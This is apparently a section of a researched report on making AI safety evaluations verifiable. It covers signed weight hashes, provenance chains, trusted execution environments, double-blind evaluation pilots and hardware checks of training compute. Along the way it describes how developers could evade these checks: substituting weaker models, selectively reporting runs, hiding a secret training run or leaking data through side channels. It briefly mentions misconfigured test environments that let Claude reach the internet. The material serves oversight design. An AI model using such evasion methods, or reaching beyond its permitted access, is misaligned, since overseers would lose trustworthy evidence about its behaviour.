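All of this still depends on the evaluation system recording what really happened, for which trusted hardware or a mathematical proof could provide evidence.

### The same model with a different hash

The hash 7b1e identifies the files that took the test, but the developer will probably not release those exact files. The team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, as OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, points out, and the deployment team usually has to adapt the model to its own servers. Three common changes alter the hash:

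- Resharding spreads the same weights over a different number of files.
- Quantising rounds the weights to fewer digits, so that the model needs less memory.
- Merging an adapter adds a small, separately trained set of weights to the main ones.

Resharding changes the usual kind of weight hash, even though it does not affect what the model can do. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a signing method in which a program lists the path and hash of every file, so moving the weights from 20 files to 40 produces a completely different list. A developer can avoid this by hashing each named block of weights instead of each file, then combining those hashes in a fixed order.

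No hashing method solves the problem for the other two changes, because they alter the numbers themselves. Rounding might reduce the tasks C solves from 31 to 29, or it might make C less likely to refuse dangerous requests. An adapter can have a much larger effect, since a developer could train one specifically to make a model better at hacking.

The product that customers use also includes prompts and filters, and it may route easy questions to a smaller model. A single hash for the product would have to cover all the models, prompts, filters and routing rules, so it would change whenever somebody edited a prompt. It is more practical to hash each component separately and log an updated list of components and their hashes with every change. The developer's policy then has to state which changes require a new test.

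### Chaining one hash to the next

To connect the tested model to the released one, the developer can sign a record of every transformation. Suppose the deployment team quantises C and then reshards it:

1. The first record gives the input hash 7b1e, the hash of the quantising program, its settings and the output hash 2fd8.
2. The second gives the input hash 2fd8, the hash of the resharding program and the output hash 90ac. It also contains the hash of the first record.
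3. The server that customers use loads the files with hash 90ac.

A checker starts at 90ac and works back to 7b1e, where it finds the test result. The chain breaks if a record is missing or if someone altered the model between two steps.

The chain shows which version was tested, but not that the released version behaves the same way, so the developer should rerun E, or at least a sample of its tasks, on the quantised model. If the chain includes an adapter, the checker should ask for the adapter's training record.

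An auditor with access to the weights can check some of these steps by repeating them. Resharding and simple rounding give the same output every time, so the auditor only has to run the program and compare hashes. But *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that repeating training with identical code and data can produce different weights, and that for a large model it would also be very expensive.

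Their proof of concept, a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, instead uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. When the machine starts, the chip records hashes of its basic software. It then ties the training procedure and data to the finished weights in one certificate. Aguirre and Millet write that a checker could use this to confirm that fine-tuning added no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned models and data as an unsolved problem. The certificate can show which data went in, but somebody still has to examine that data. The system covered only fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, and it required public data and Microsoft's Azure cloud. No third party had audited it, and they gave no figure for how much it slowed the work.

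*Atlas*, by Spoczynski and two colleagues at Intel, covers more of a model's life cycle. A program attached to the training system hashes everything that enters or leaves each step, and the step runs in a trusted execution environment. The program then signs a record of the step that contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. In tests, this added less than 8% to training time. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from fine-tuning small models such as BERT, a language model from 2018. Support for graphics processors, which do nearly all the computation in training a frontier model, was still incomplete.

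For test scores, *Laminator* is the closest match. It runs an evaluation in a trusted execution environment and signs the accuracy together with hashes of the model, the test data and the program that computed the accuracy, so a checker can tell which grader the developer used. Producing the signed record added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test. However, the largest model took up only 59 megabytes, about a ten-thousandth the size of C. Duddu and colleagues also compared against a test already running in the protected environment, so the 0.35% excludes any slowdown from the environment itself.

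Signing every answer separately added much more time, between 40% and almost 4,000%. The highest figure comes from a tiny model that needed less than a millisecond per answer, while the hardware signature took about 29 milliseconds. A large language model that spends several seconds on an answer would hardly be slowed.

### Formats that already exist

A developer can base these records on an existing format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format for signing the models themselves. It lists the hashes of all of a model's files, and can include those of its configuration and datasets, and a single signature covers the list. The format has a place for further information, such as the training data and the hardware, but the tools did not yet support it. An OMS signature therefore shows who published the files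 and that nobody has changed them since, but it contains nothing about tests. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software alpha in October 2025, six months after version 1.0.

Signing can be almost invisible to researchers. In the set-up that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends, a researcher saves a model as usual. The training system then obtains a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign the model, so there is no long-lived key to steal. The system stores the signature in a public log.

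Two older projects from software security deal with the steps between files. SLSA (Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of increasingly strict rules for recording how a program was built, and developers have begun to use it for fine-tuning. With in-toto, the owner of a process specifies in advance who may carry out each step and in what order, and a checker can confirm that the signed records follow that plan. For C, the plan might require the evaluation system to sign a result, the safety team to sign a review and the officer to sign an approval, in that order, so a release without the review would fail the check.

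Signed records also need a log. In June 2026, the IETF published a general design for one, known as SCITT, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). The developer signs a statement and submits it to a log service. The service checks it against a registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof. Birkholz and colleagues mention test results and release approvals among the statements such a log could hold.

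The contents of a statement may be encrypted, so the service applies its policy only to the information outside them, such as the signer and the subject. It could reject an approval signed by an unauthorised employee, but it could reject one for a model that failed its test only if the developer also put the result outside the contents. The subject label is meant to help checkers find every statement about one model, but the signer chooses it, as with Crosby and Wallach's labels. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a developer's contract with a log service should require both.

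### TRACE

The newest specification is TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a format for records about AI agents. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the Linux Foundation. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance and that the Coalition for Secure AI would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition. The foundation also reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, many of which may have been automatic.

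The example record in *TRACE v0.1*, the software's PyPI download page, has fields for the weight hash, the hardware and its measured software, the hash of the policy in force, the number of tool calls the agent made, a hash of those calls and a link to a public log. TRACE reuses existing standards, including SLSA and SCITT, and lets a checker verify a record without contacting its issuer, which are both good choices. But the example has no field for a test, a score, a grader or the person who approved a release, so a developer would have to add half of the fields that a safety evaluation needs.

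Some of the existing fields provide weaker evidence than they appear to. The example agent uses one of Anthropic's Claude models. A company that accesses such a model over the internet never has the weights, so it would have to copy the weight hash from Anthropic. The example's two dates also disagree, since the issue time works out to 23 June 2025 but the name of the log entry gives 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the sample, but a real record with the same mistake would still have a valid signature.

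OPAQUE cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. A TRACE record could have shown which policy file the system loaded, but not whether that policy was right. The TRACE specification is a developer preview that may change before version 1.0, so basing a legal requirement on it now would be risky.

### The work for a developer

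Suppose a developer runs 5,000 evaluations a week. With two records per run, the log receives 10,000 entries a week, or about one a minute, and the tree grows by less than a megabyte.

The transcripts take up much more space. A million a week at one megabyte each come to a terabyte a week. Duddu and colleagues' system hashed a large set of images at about 90 megabytes a second, and at that rate one processor would hash a terabyte in about three hours. After a year the developer would have 52 terabytes, which would cost about $72,000 a year to store at the cloud price MerkleMap used for certificate logs. Many developers presumably keep these files already.

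The same system read single model files at about 600 megabytes a second, so hashing a 600-gigabyte model would take about 17 minutes. Hashing each checkpoint once would take 14 hours of processor time a week, compared with 58 days for hashing the model at every run. The developer could hash each checkpoint once and keep it in storage that nobody can overwrite. It could also hash 40 parts of the model in parallel, cutting the wait to under half a minute if the disks could keep up.

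Most of the effort would go into changing how people work:

- The training team makes the save command hash and sign every checkpoint.
- The evaluation team changes its launcher so that a run cannot load a model until the log has returned a receipt.
- The deployment team records each transformation, and sets its servers to refuse weights that have no chain back to a tested checkpoint.
- Reviewers and officers sign forms that contain the result's hash, and stop approving releases by email.
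- The security team looks after the keys, which the evaluation team should not control.
- The legal team decides how long to keep transcripts and salts.

The software need not be large. The library that writes records for *Atlas* has about 2,300 lines of code, though connecting a real company's launchers, trackers and servers would take considerably more. A plausible guess is five engineers for six months, then one or two to maintain the system, but nobody appears to have published a measured figure.

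Researchers are likely to object most to the launcher. They often try a few tasks from a notebook (an interactive page for running code) to see whether an idea works, and they will not want every attempt permanently recorded. The launcher could log these runs automatically, like any others, and let researchers label a run as exploratory only before it starts. An auditor could then ask to see a sample of the exploratory runs, including any that used the exercises from E.

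## Evaluations run inside trusted hardware

The launcher and the scoring program run on the developer's machines, so the developer can alter them to report 71 solved tasks as 31 before anything reaches the log. If the test runs inside a processor's trusted execution environment (TEE), the chip signs a statement about the software that produced the score. The strength of this evidence depends on which software the chip measured and who has access to the chip.

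### From power-on to the release of the weights

Suppose an auditor wrote evaluation E and wants to keep its 200 exercises secret, while the developer wants to keep the weights of C secret. Both can send their files to the same TEE, but neither should do so before it knows which program will receive them. The procedure for finding out is called remote attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe it roughly as follows:

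1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each processor, which derives a private key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a signature from a genuine chip.
2. When the TEE starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware to the operating system to the program that runs the test. This is known as measured boot.
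3. The TEE creates a fresh pair of keys for receiving files.
4. The developer and the auditor each send a random number. In reply, the chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes from step 2 and the fresh public key.
5. Each party checks the signature and the random number, then compares the hashes with those of the software image that both have approved.
6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights for the TEE's fresh key, the auditor does the same with the exercises, and both send their files.

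The random number prevents the machine's owner from reusing an old report made when the machine ran different software. The report must include the fresh key because the owner could otherwise show a valid report from one machine and receive the files on another.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes another way to do the last step. The developer stores the weights encrypted, and a key service releases the decryption key only to a TEE that presents the correct attestation report.

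Step 5 works only if the checker knows what code the approved hash represents. Trask and colleagues therefore want the image built from public source code so that anyone who repeats the build gets an identical file. The auditor can then rebuild the image or rely on someone else who has, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted image. Somebody also has to read the code, because an approved image that lets an administrator log in remotely would let them change the program after the chip has signed the report.

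Outsiders can't inspect the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in firmware, so the checker has to trust Intel or AMD for those. The checker can still refuse a chip whose firmware is older than a chosen version.

Apple publishes the software hashes for its AI servers in a log. Google's Private AI Compute, a similar service, issues credentials to a server only after comparing the server's attestation with "internal reference values", according to a Google document quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. That comparison protects Google against a compromised server, but an outsider cannot repeat it without those values.

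### Adding the GPU

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the weights have to move between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the GPU. Designers can attach an ordinary GPU to the processor's TEE or use a GPU with its own protected area. A GPU with its own protected area decrypts data only in its private memory, turns off debugging features that could expose the data, and signs its own attestation report.

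With a protected GPU, the main processor may just pass along encrypted files that it cannot read. More often, it decrypts the files and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so both chips need a TEE. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives a working example, in which Intel's tools attest the processor and an NVIDIA service attests an H100 GPU. A checker who looked only at the processor's report would not know whether the GPU was protected. If it wasn't, the machine's owner might read the weights or interfere with the answers.

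### A complete audit of a small model

*Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl and three colleagues at Cambridge, takes a model from preparation to everyday use in three stages, each in its own TEE:

- **Preparation**, which is optional, quantises the weights. The TEE signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller one.
- **Audit** loads the encrypted model, test code and test data. The test runs in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the model or the test cannot interfere with the rest of the TEE. The result and a signed statement go into a public log.
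- **Use** begins with the TEE fetching those statements and loading the model, and it stops if the hash is wrong. Each answer then comes with a signature that ties it to the model, the audit result and the customer's prompt.

A customer who receives a dangerous answer can show the signature to a regulator as evidence of what the audit missed.

The design has six security goals. The attestation should identify the model and the audit, the weights and test data should stay secret, and outsiders should be able to rebuild the environment. No data should carry over between sessions, and customers should be able to authenticate each answer. Schnabl and colleagues start a fresh TEE for every session to prevent data from carrying over. Copying even their small model into a TEE took up to two minutes, so starting a fresh one for every session would be hard with millions of customers.

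The pseudocode for the audit stage appears to contain a mistake. In it, the chip signs the hashes of the model and the audit but not the score, although the text says the signature covers all three. If someone implemented the pseudocode as printed, the developer could change the score and the signature would still be valid.

The team's prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment (TEE). The enclaves had no protected GPU, so the model ran on CPUs with its weights rounded to 4 bits each. The team used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

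| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct on knowledge test | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No TEE, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No TEE, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| GPU without TEE, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

The audit ran about 110 times slower in the TEE than on a GPU and cost about 48 times as much. The paper gives a cost ratio of 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with a processor that had no TEE. Most of the slowdown came from not using a GPU. When the audit ran on four cores with and without the TEE, the TEE reduced the speed by only about 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine.

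If a model of this size took evaluation E and wrote 20,000 tokens per exercise, generating all 4 million tokens would take 25 days and cost $232 in the TEE, compared with five and a half hours and about $5 on the GPU. Few developers would object to the cost, but most would not accept a 25-day delay before every release.

### Auditing a rounded copy

The preparation stage is needed because the prototype's TEE was too small for the full model. A developer could audit the 4-bit copy and release the original. *Attestable Audits* treats the copy's result as a valid approximation of the original's, but the signed statement proves only where the copy came from.

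A test for dangerous abilities run on a rounded copy would probably understate what the original can do. The 4-bit model's knowledge score was about an eighth lower than the 16-bit model's. If rounding weakened C by the same proportion and the copy solved 45 exercises, the original would solve about 52, which is over the developer's threshold of 50. The comparison between the 4-bit and 16-bit models exaggerates the effect of rounding, because they also differed in how much text they could take in at once. In a separate test that counted only readable answers, the 4-bit model scored 56.2% and an 8-bit one 57.5%.

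The results for toxic answers are harder to interpret because there were so few of them. The 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions produced 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. The paper suggests that rounding may have had little effect, but chance could easily hide a real difference.

A developer that can run the full set of exercises only on a copy should run a sample of them on both versions and lower the copy's threshold by the difference it finds. It could also release only the copy, so that the released model is the model it tested.

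### Trials between organisations

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tried out a joint evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public material in place of real secrets. GPT-2, a small, old model, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The evaluation ran on an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

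Each side supplied a mock version of its files so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real ones. Both sides then reviewed and signed the code. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Some participants asked for a simple sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser.

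The first trial with secret weights and prompts came two years later. Google DeepMind announced it on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an auditing institute, tested the Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with private prompts about harmful content in a local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

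The program that runs a model can also reveal trade secrets, and so can an evaluator's analysis code, so Trask and Messing's team lets each side hide parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only functions on an agreed list, such as basic arithmetic on arrays of numbers, and none of these functions can send data out of the TEE.

This test was much more convincing than the one in 2024, although Google staff wrote the technical report together with the evaluators and OpenMined. Its main purpose was to keep the questions out of future training data, not to prove a developer's claim. To support the claim about C, the signed result would also have to contain the weight hash, as in *Attestable Audits*. Otherwise the developer could load a weaker model into a genuine TEE.

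The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic proposes a design, which Anthropic called an early sketch, and does not report a trial. Anthropic says the aim is to process encrypted data that only servers that can prove they are trustworthy can read. Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, the company whose misconfigured test environments let Claude reach the internet. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

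### Models too large for one GPU

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could verify AI development. According to the organisers' report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), current TEE systems are typically unsuitable for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. The published trials are consistent with that. The H100 in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* has 94 gigabytes of memory, so a 600-gigabyte model would need at least seven of them. Rounding the model's weights from 16 bits to 4 would still leave 150 gigabytes, too much for one H100.

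When a model runs across several GPUs, the GPUs constantly exchange partial results, so the links between them need protection too. *Attestable Audits* noted in 2025 that protected GPUs could not yet work together, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the links out of their design. According to the 2024 trial's report, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal confidential details of a model.

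Estimates of the overhead differ widely. The reports on both OpenMined trials cite a slowdown of less than 5%, which the later report takes from a 2023 NVIDIA article about the H100. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version with protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use. Neither figure was measured on a frontier model spread over a rack of GPUs.

Newer racks that encrypt the links between their chips could remove the memory limit and make the workshop's judgement out of date, but there appears to be no public, independent measurement of one running a multi-terabyte model. A developer could settle the question for its own model by running the same evaluation with the protection on and off and publishing how long each run took.

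### The owner of the machine

TEEs were a response to the worry that a cloud company might spy on its customers or run something other than what they asked for. Trask and Messing's team explains that the guarantee holds as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire. With safety records, the worry is that the developer might cheat, and the developer may own the building that houses the chip.

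Research published in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protections of leading TEEs. This is the most serious objection to relying on hardware attestation. A machine's owner who obtained its chip's private key could sign a report about a test that never took place, and the report would pass every check.

Vendors do not claim to stop every physical attack. NVIDIA's paper on the H100, as quoted by noze, excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the threats the chip protects against. *Attestable Audits* makes a broader claim. It lists physical attackers among the adversaries its design should withstand, and relies on encrypted memory to stop them. It is safer to plan around NVIDIA's narrower claim.

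In the 2026 trial, Google DeepMind's model ran in Google's cloud, so the evaluators relied on hardware in Google's own data centres to keep their questions from Google. This was reasonable for a pilot in which Google had little to gain from cheating, but the same arrangement would provide much weaker evidence in a test that decided whether Google could release a model. The 2024 trial used Microsoft's cloud, where neither the developer nor the evaluator controlled the machine.

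Putting the machine on a guarded site is the most direct remedy. A government institute or an independent company could run the site and allow the developer in only under supervision. The developer would then worry that the operator might steal its model weights, so both parties might insist on cameras and on being present whenever anyone opened a cabinet.

If the machine has to stay in the developer's own data centre, *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests enclosures that prevent tampering or at least detect and record it. Researchers are also working on ways to detect tampering from changes in the hardware's physical properties. Someone who does not work for the developer would need to inspect the enclosure regularly. Even so, according to the workshop report, attestation from hardware in an adversary's own data centre is not enough against a government-level opponent unless outside measurements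 support it.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that the same audit could run separately on different kinds of TEE from several vendors. Suppose there are three kinds, and each has an independent 5% chance of being broken. A checker who accepts the score only if all three agree can be deceived only if all three are broken, which has a 1 in 8,000 chance. But the weights and the exercises are then in three places, so the chance that they leak from at least one rises from 5% to about 14%. The three processors might also all be connected to NVIDIA GPUs, in which case a weakness in the GPU would affect every run.

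A signed report can also become less trustworthy over time. If someone discovers a flaw in a type of chip in May, reports signed on those chips in March will still pass verification. As with a stolen key, a witnessed log shows which reports predate the discovery, but the developer might have known about the flaw before anyone else.

### What a genuine signature leaves open

The trials so far have mostly involved prompts and written answers. For E, C also needs tools and something to attack. A small target system can go into the approved image, where measured boot covers it. A larger one would need its own TEE and report. Without that report, the developer could run a target that never responds, and the chip would sign an accurate record of C's low score. No one can attest a live website someone else runs, so a test that uses one can at most preserve an exact record of what C sent and received.

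Attestation could have made the isolation of Irregular's test environments easier to check. If the approved image contains no software for reaching the internet, its hash is much better evidence of isolation than a form marked "isolated". But the hash covers only what is inside the TEE, so if isolation depends on a firewall elsewhere in the data centre, someone still has to test the firewall.

A chip will also sign the result of a poor test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* notes that a funding decision can be bad even if every attestation check passes. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, for example, the test code skipped any prompt too long for the model and counted unreadable answers as wrong. Leaving out the unreadable answers raises the knowledge score from 51.4% to 57.4%. The chip would sign either score, so the checker has to read the test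 code to know which one was reported.

Even a well-written test may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that testing a whole system or several agents, rather than just a model, adds more sources of variation to the result.

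Finally, the developer can run C on ordinary machines as often as it likes and use the TEE only for the run it wants to show. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that one leading company tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the one that scored best. Attestation could have given all 27 results valid signatures. A developer that launches the TEE itself can also switch it off, so it could abandon a run and blame a fault.

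Keeping the exercises secret helps with this. If only the auditor holds E, the developer needs the auditor to approve the code and send the exercises to a new TEE for each run, so the auditor can count the runs, including any that stopped early. The developer can still rehearse with similar exercises of its own, and the method doesn't help with tests that the developer wrote.

Encrypting the weights could extend the count to other tests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for models with dangerous abilities, a developer might keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even its own staff have no direct access to them. If the key service also logged every release of the key, a checker could see each time a TEE loaded C and ask what it was for. The log would be complete only if no unencrypted copy existed, since even one unencrypted backup could be used to run C without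 leaving an entry.

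## Hardware evidence of training compute

A key service can log every time a TEE loads C only because the developer has disclosed that C exists. If the developer secretly trains another model, D, the log will contain no entries for it, and every record about C will still verify. But training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation (compute), and the chips it requires are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide in large numbers.

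Compute can also decide which models a developer has to test. The EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold, and a developer's own policy might promise a full set of tests for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer could skip those tests by understating the size of a run, without falsifying any scores. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey by Scher and Thiergart at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats the size of a run as a rough proxy for danger. They expect this proxy to become less reliable because better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with less compute.

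### Counting chip-hours

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that a cloud provider could apply to its own allocation and billing records:

compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40% does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

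In compute accounting, the developer adds up all the work that a checker has verified and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a hidden run. The remainder has to be small, because a run of 10^26 operations needs only 8% of the roughly 877 million chip-hours that 100,000 chips supply in a year. If 10,000 of those chips were unattested, they could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. The same run would take only 0.8% of the capacity of a developer with a million chips, so larger developers need more accurate accounts.

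Utilisation is the least reliable number in the formula. A developer that achieves 40% but reports 30% makes a run of 10^26 operations look like 7.5 × 10^25. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run declared as 10^25 operations takes 1.5 × 10^25 with the repeats included. A developer that claimed these repeats without doing them could use a third of the declared chip time for something else.

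Cloud providers already collect much of the data needed to measure training compute, for billing and fraud detection, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They would have to compare records, because a customer could split one training run across several providers. A developer that owns its data centre writes its own allocation records, so the checker needs evidence from the hardware.

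### Chips that log their own work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips record traces of the models they train:

1. At random moments, the chip's built-in firmware pauses the chip and hashes the part of the model's weights in its memory. It stores the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the checker trusts.
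2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a registry of owners, checks their serial numbers, reads the hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the transcript of a run that would have created those weights.

The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because the developer could otherwise load a harmless model just before each one. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, the 29-day run on 100,000 chips would leave about 290,000 hashes. An inspector who found one of them could ask for the transcript.

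Shavit calculates that, for a threshold of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, about 60 inspections a year among 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of catching a violation within a month of its end. This holds for runs that reach twice the threshold, because early snapshots of a forbidden run look like those of a smaller, permitted one. For a threshold of about 3 × 10^23 operations, the size of GPT-3's training run, the inspector would need more than 24,000 inspections, so the method suits only very large runs.

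The checker has to trust the registry of chip owners and the chipmaker, which writes and signs the firmware. Many chips sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and their owners might be unable to add them. Shavit doesn't estimate the total overhead but notes that developers would accept 1% much more readily than 20%. The proposal is a high-level design with several unsolved problems. One is that the firmware can't reliably distinguish a training run from a climate simulation, so some chips would need exemptions. As a result, the guarantee would cover only the chips that their owner submits to monitoring.

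Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) move the monitoring to a second, secure processor. In the version that Scher and Thiergart find most promising in the near term, this processor sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof box that destroys the chip if somebody interferes with the box. The processor could count the AI chip's operations, log the contents of its memory or control which other chips it works with. A regulator could license each chip for a certain amount of compute and renew the licence if the logs matched the developer's declarations.

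Everyone would have to trust the secure processor and the box, but the checker would not need to know where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test this version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, while building the same security into the AI chips would take perhaps three to five years. They do not estimate the price. Because a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, the box would have to be extremely reliable before any developer installed 100,000 of them.

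### Taps on the cables

A third design records what enters and leaves the cluster, without modifying the chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes network taps that hash all the traffic between a group of servers and the outside world. The checker receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the traffic. Later, the checker picks some hashes at random, and the developer sends the matching traffic to an isolated auditing room inside its own data centre.

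The room contains at least three separate sets of computers. The developer, the checker and a third party each trust a different set. Each set repeats the declared computation and checks whether that computation complied with the rules. A verdict leaves the room only if the sets agree. Glass splitters copy every outgoing light signal, so the developer can confirm that the checker's machines send out nothing except the verdict.

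This arrangement doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible between rival governments. Both sides still depend on guards, cameras and inspections of the cabling. The system needs no new AI chips and could mostly use parts already on sale. Cankaya's targets are a cost below 10% of that of the hardware it monitors, ideally below 1%, and installation within weeks or months, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues specify the tap in more detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). They expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts.

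Taps at the edge of a cluster are meant to stop the results of a hidden run from getting out. They do not measure operations, so the run could still take place inside. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to limit secret leaks, such as radio signals or patterns in the power supply, to less than a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a 600-gigabyte model would take about 150 years to leak out, but the same leak could carry about 125 characters of text a second, enough for somebody outside to read the hidden model's answers.

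Training is harder to monitor with network taps than a model's conversations with customers are. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than a customer's conversation contains, so the taps must either surround the entire cluster or sit on its fastest internal links. Engineers don't yet know whether splitters work well enough at those speeds.

If a developer says some chips are idle, a checker could fill their memory with random data, leaving no room for a model, and then demand pieces of that data at short notice. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a test over the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

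### What a power meter can detect

The most recent experiments try to detect training from a data centre's power use. Chips that train one model work in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be running only inference (using a finished model). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. Only one of the eight disguises they tested worked well, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

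*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses 23.4 hours of recordings from real hardware. A program that had learned what permitted work looks like detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, which is only a rough estimate because it is based on a single alarm, 100,000 chips with separate sensors would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a large site would need some way to combine the readings. The method can also fail without warning if the operator trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, because the program may then treat training as normal.

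Both experiments were designed to detect training on machines that were supposed to be doing something else. A frontier developer does not hide that it trains models, and a rhythm in the power supply of its training cluster does not show whether it is training model C or model D. Meters would be more useful on the machines that the developer says only serve customers.

### Proving how a model was trained

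A training transcript links the compute a developer declares to a particular model. Jia and colleagues proposed checking such transcripts in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally so that developers could prove they had trained a model and not stolen it. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run, along with the data and settings used between them. The checker picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the first to the second, and tests whether the result is close to the saved second checkpoint. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 operations would take about 690,000 chip-hours, or 29 days on 1,000 chips.

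Later researchers showed that a cheat could forge proofs that passed the original checks. A developer trying to hide what it did is also harder to stop than a thief. *Proof-of-Learning* aims to prevent forgeries that take less compute than the training itself, but the developer already has the genuine transcript and, as Shavit points out, might willingly use twice the compute to get away with a forbidden run.

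*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) aims to make false training transcripts harder to produce. The developer fixes the order of the data and the random starting weights in advance, so it can't choose them later to fit a false transcript. The checker then relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that fades as training continues. If the developer claims that it trained on certain data between checkpoints 40 and 41, the model should perform markedly better on those data at checkpoint 41. If it doesn't, the developer probably invented the checkpoint or didn't train on those data.

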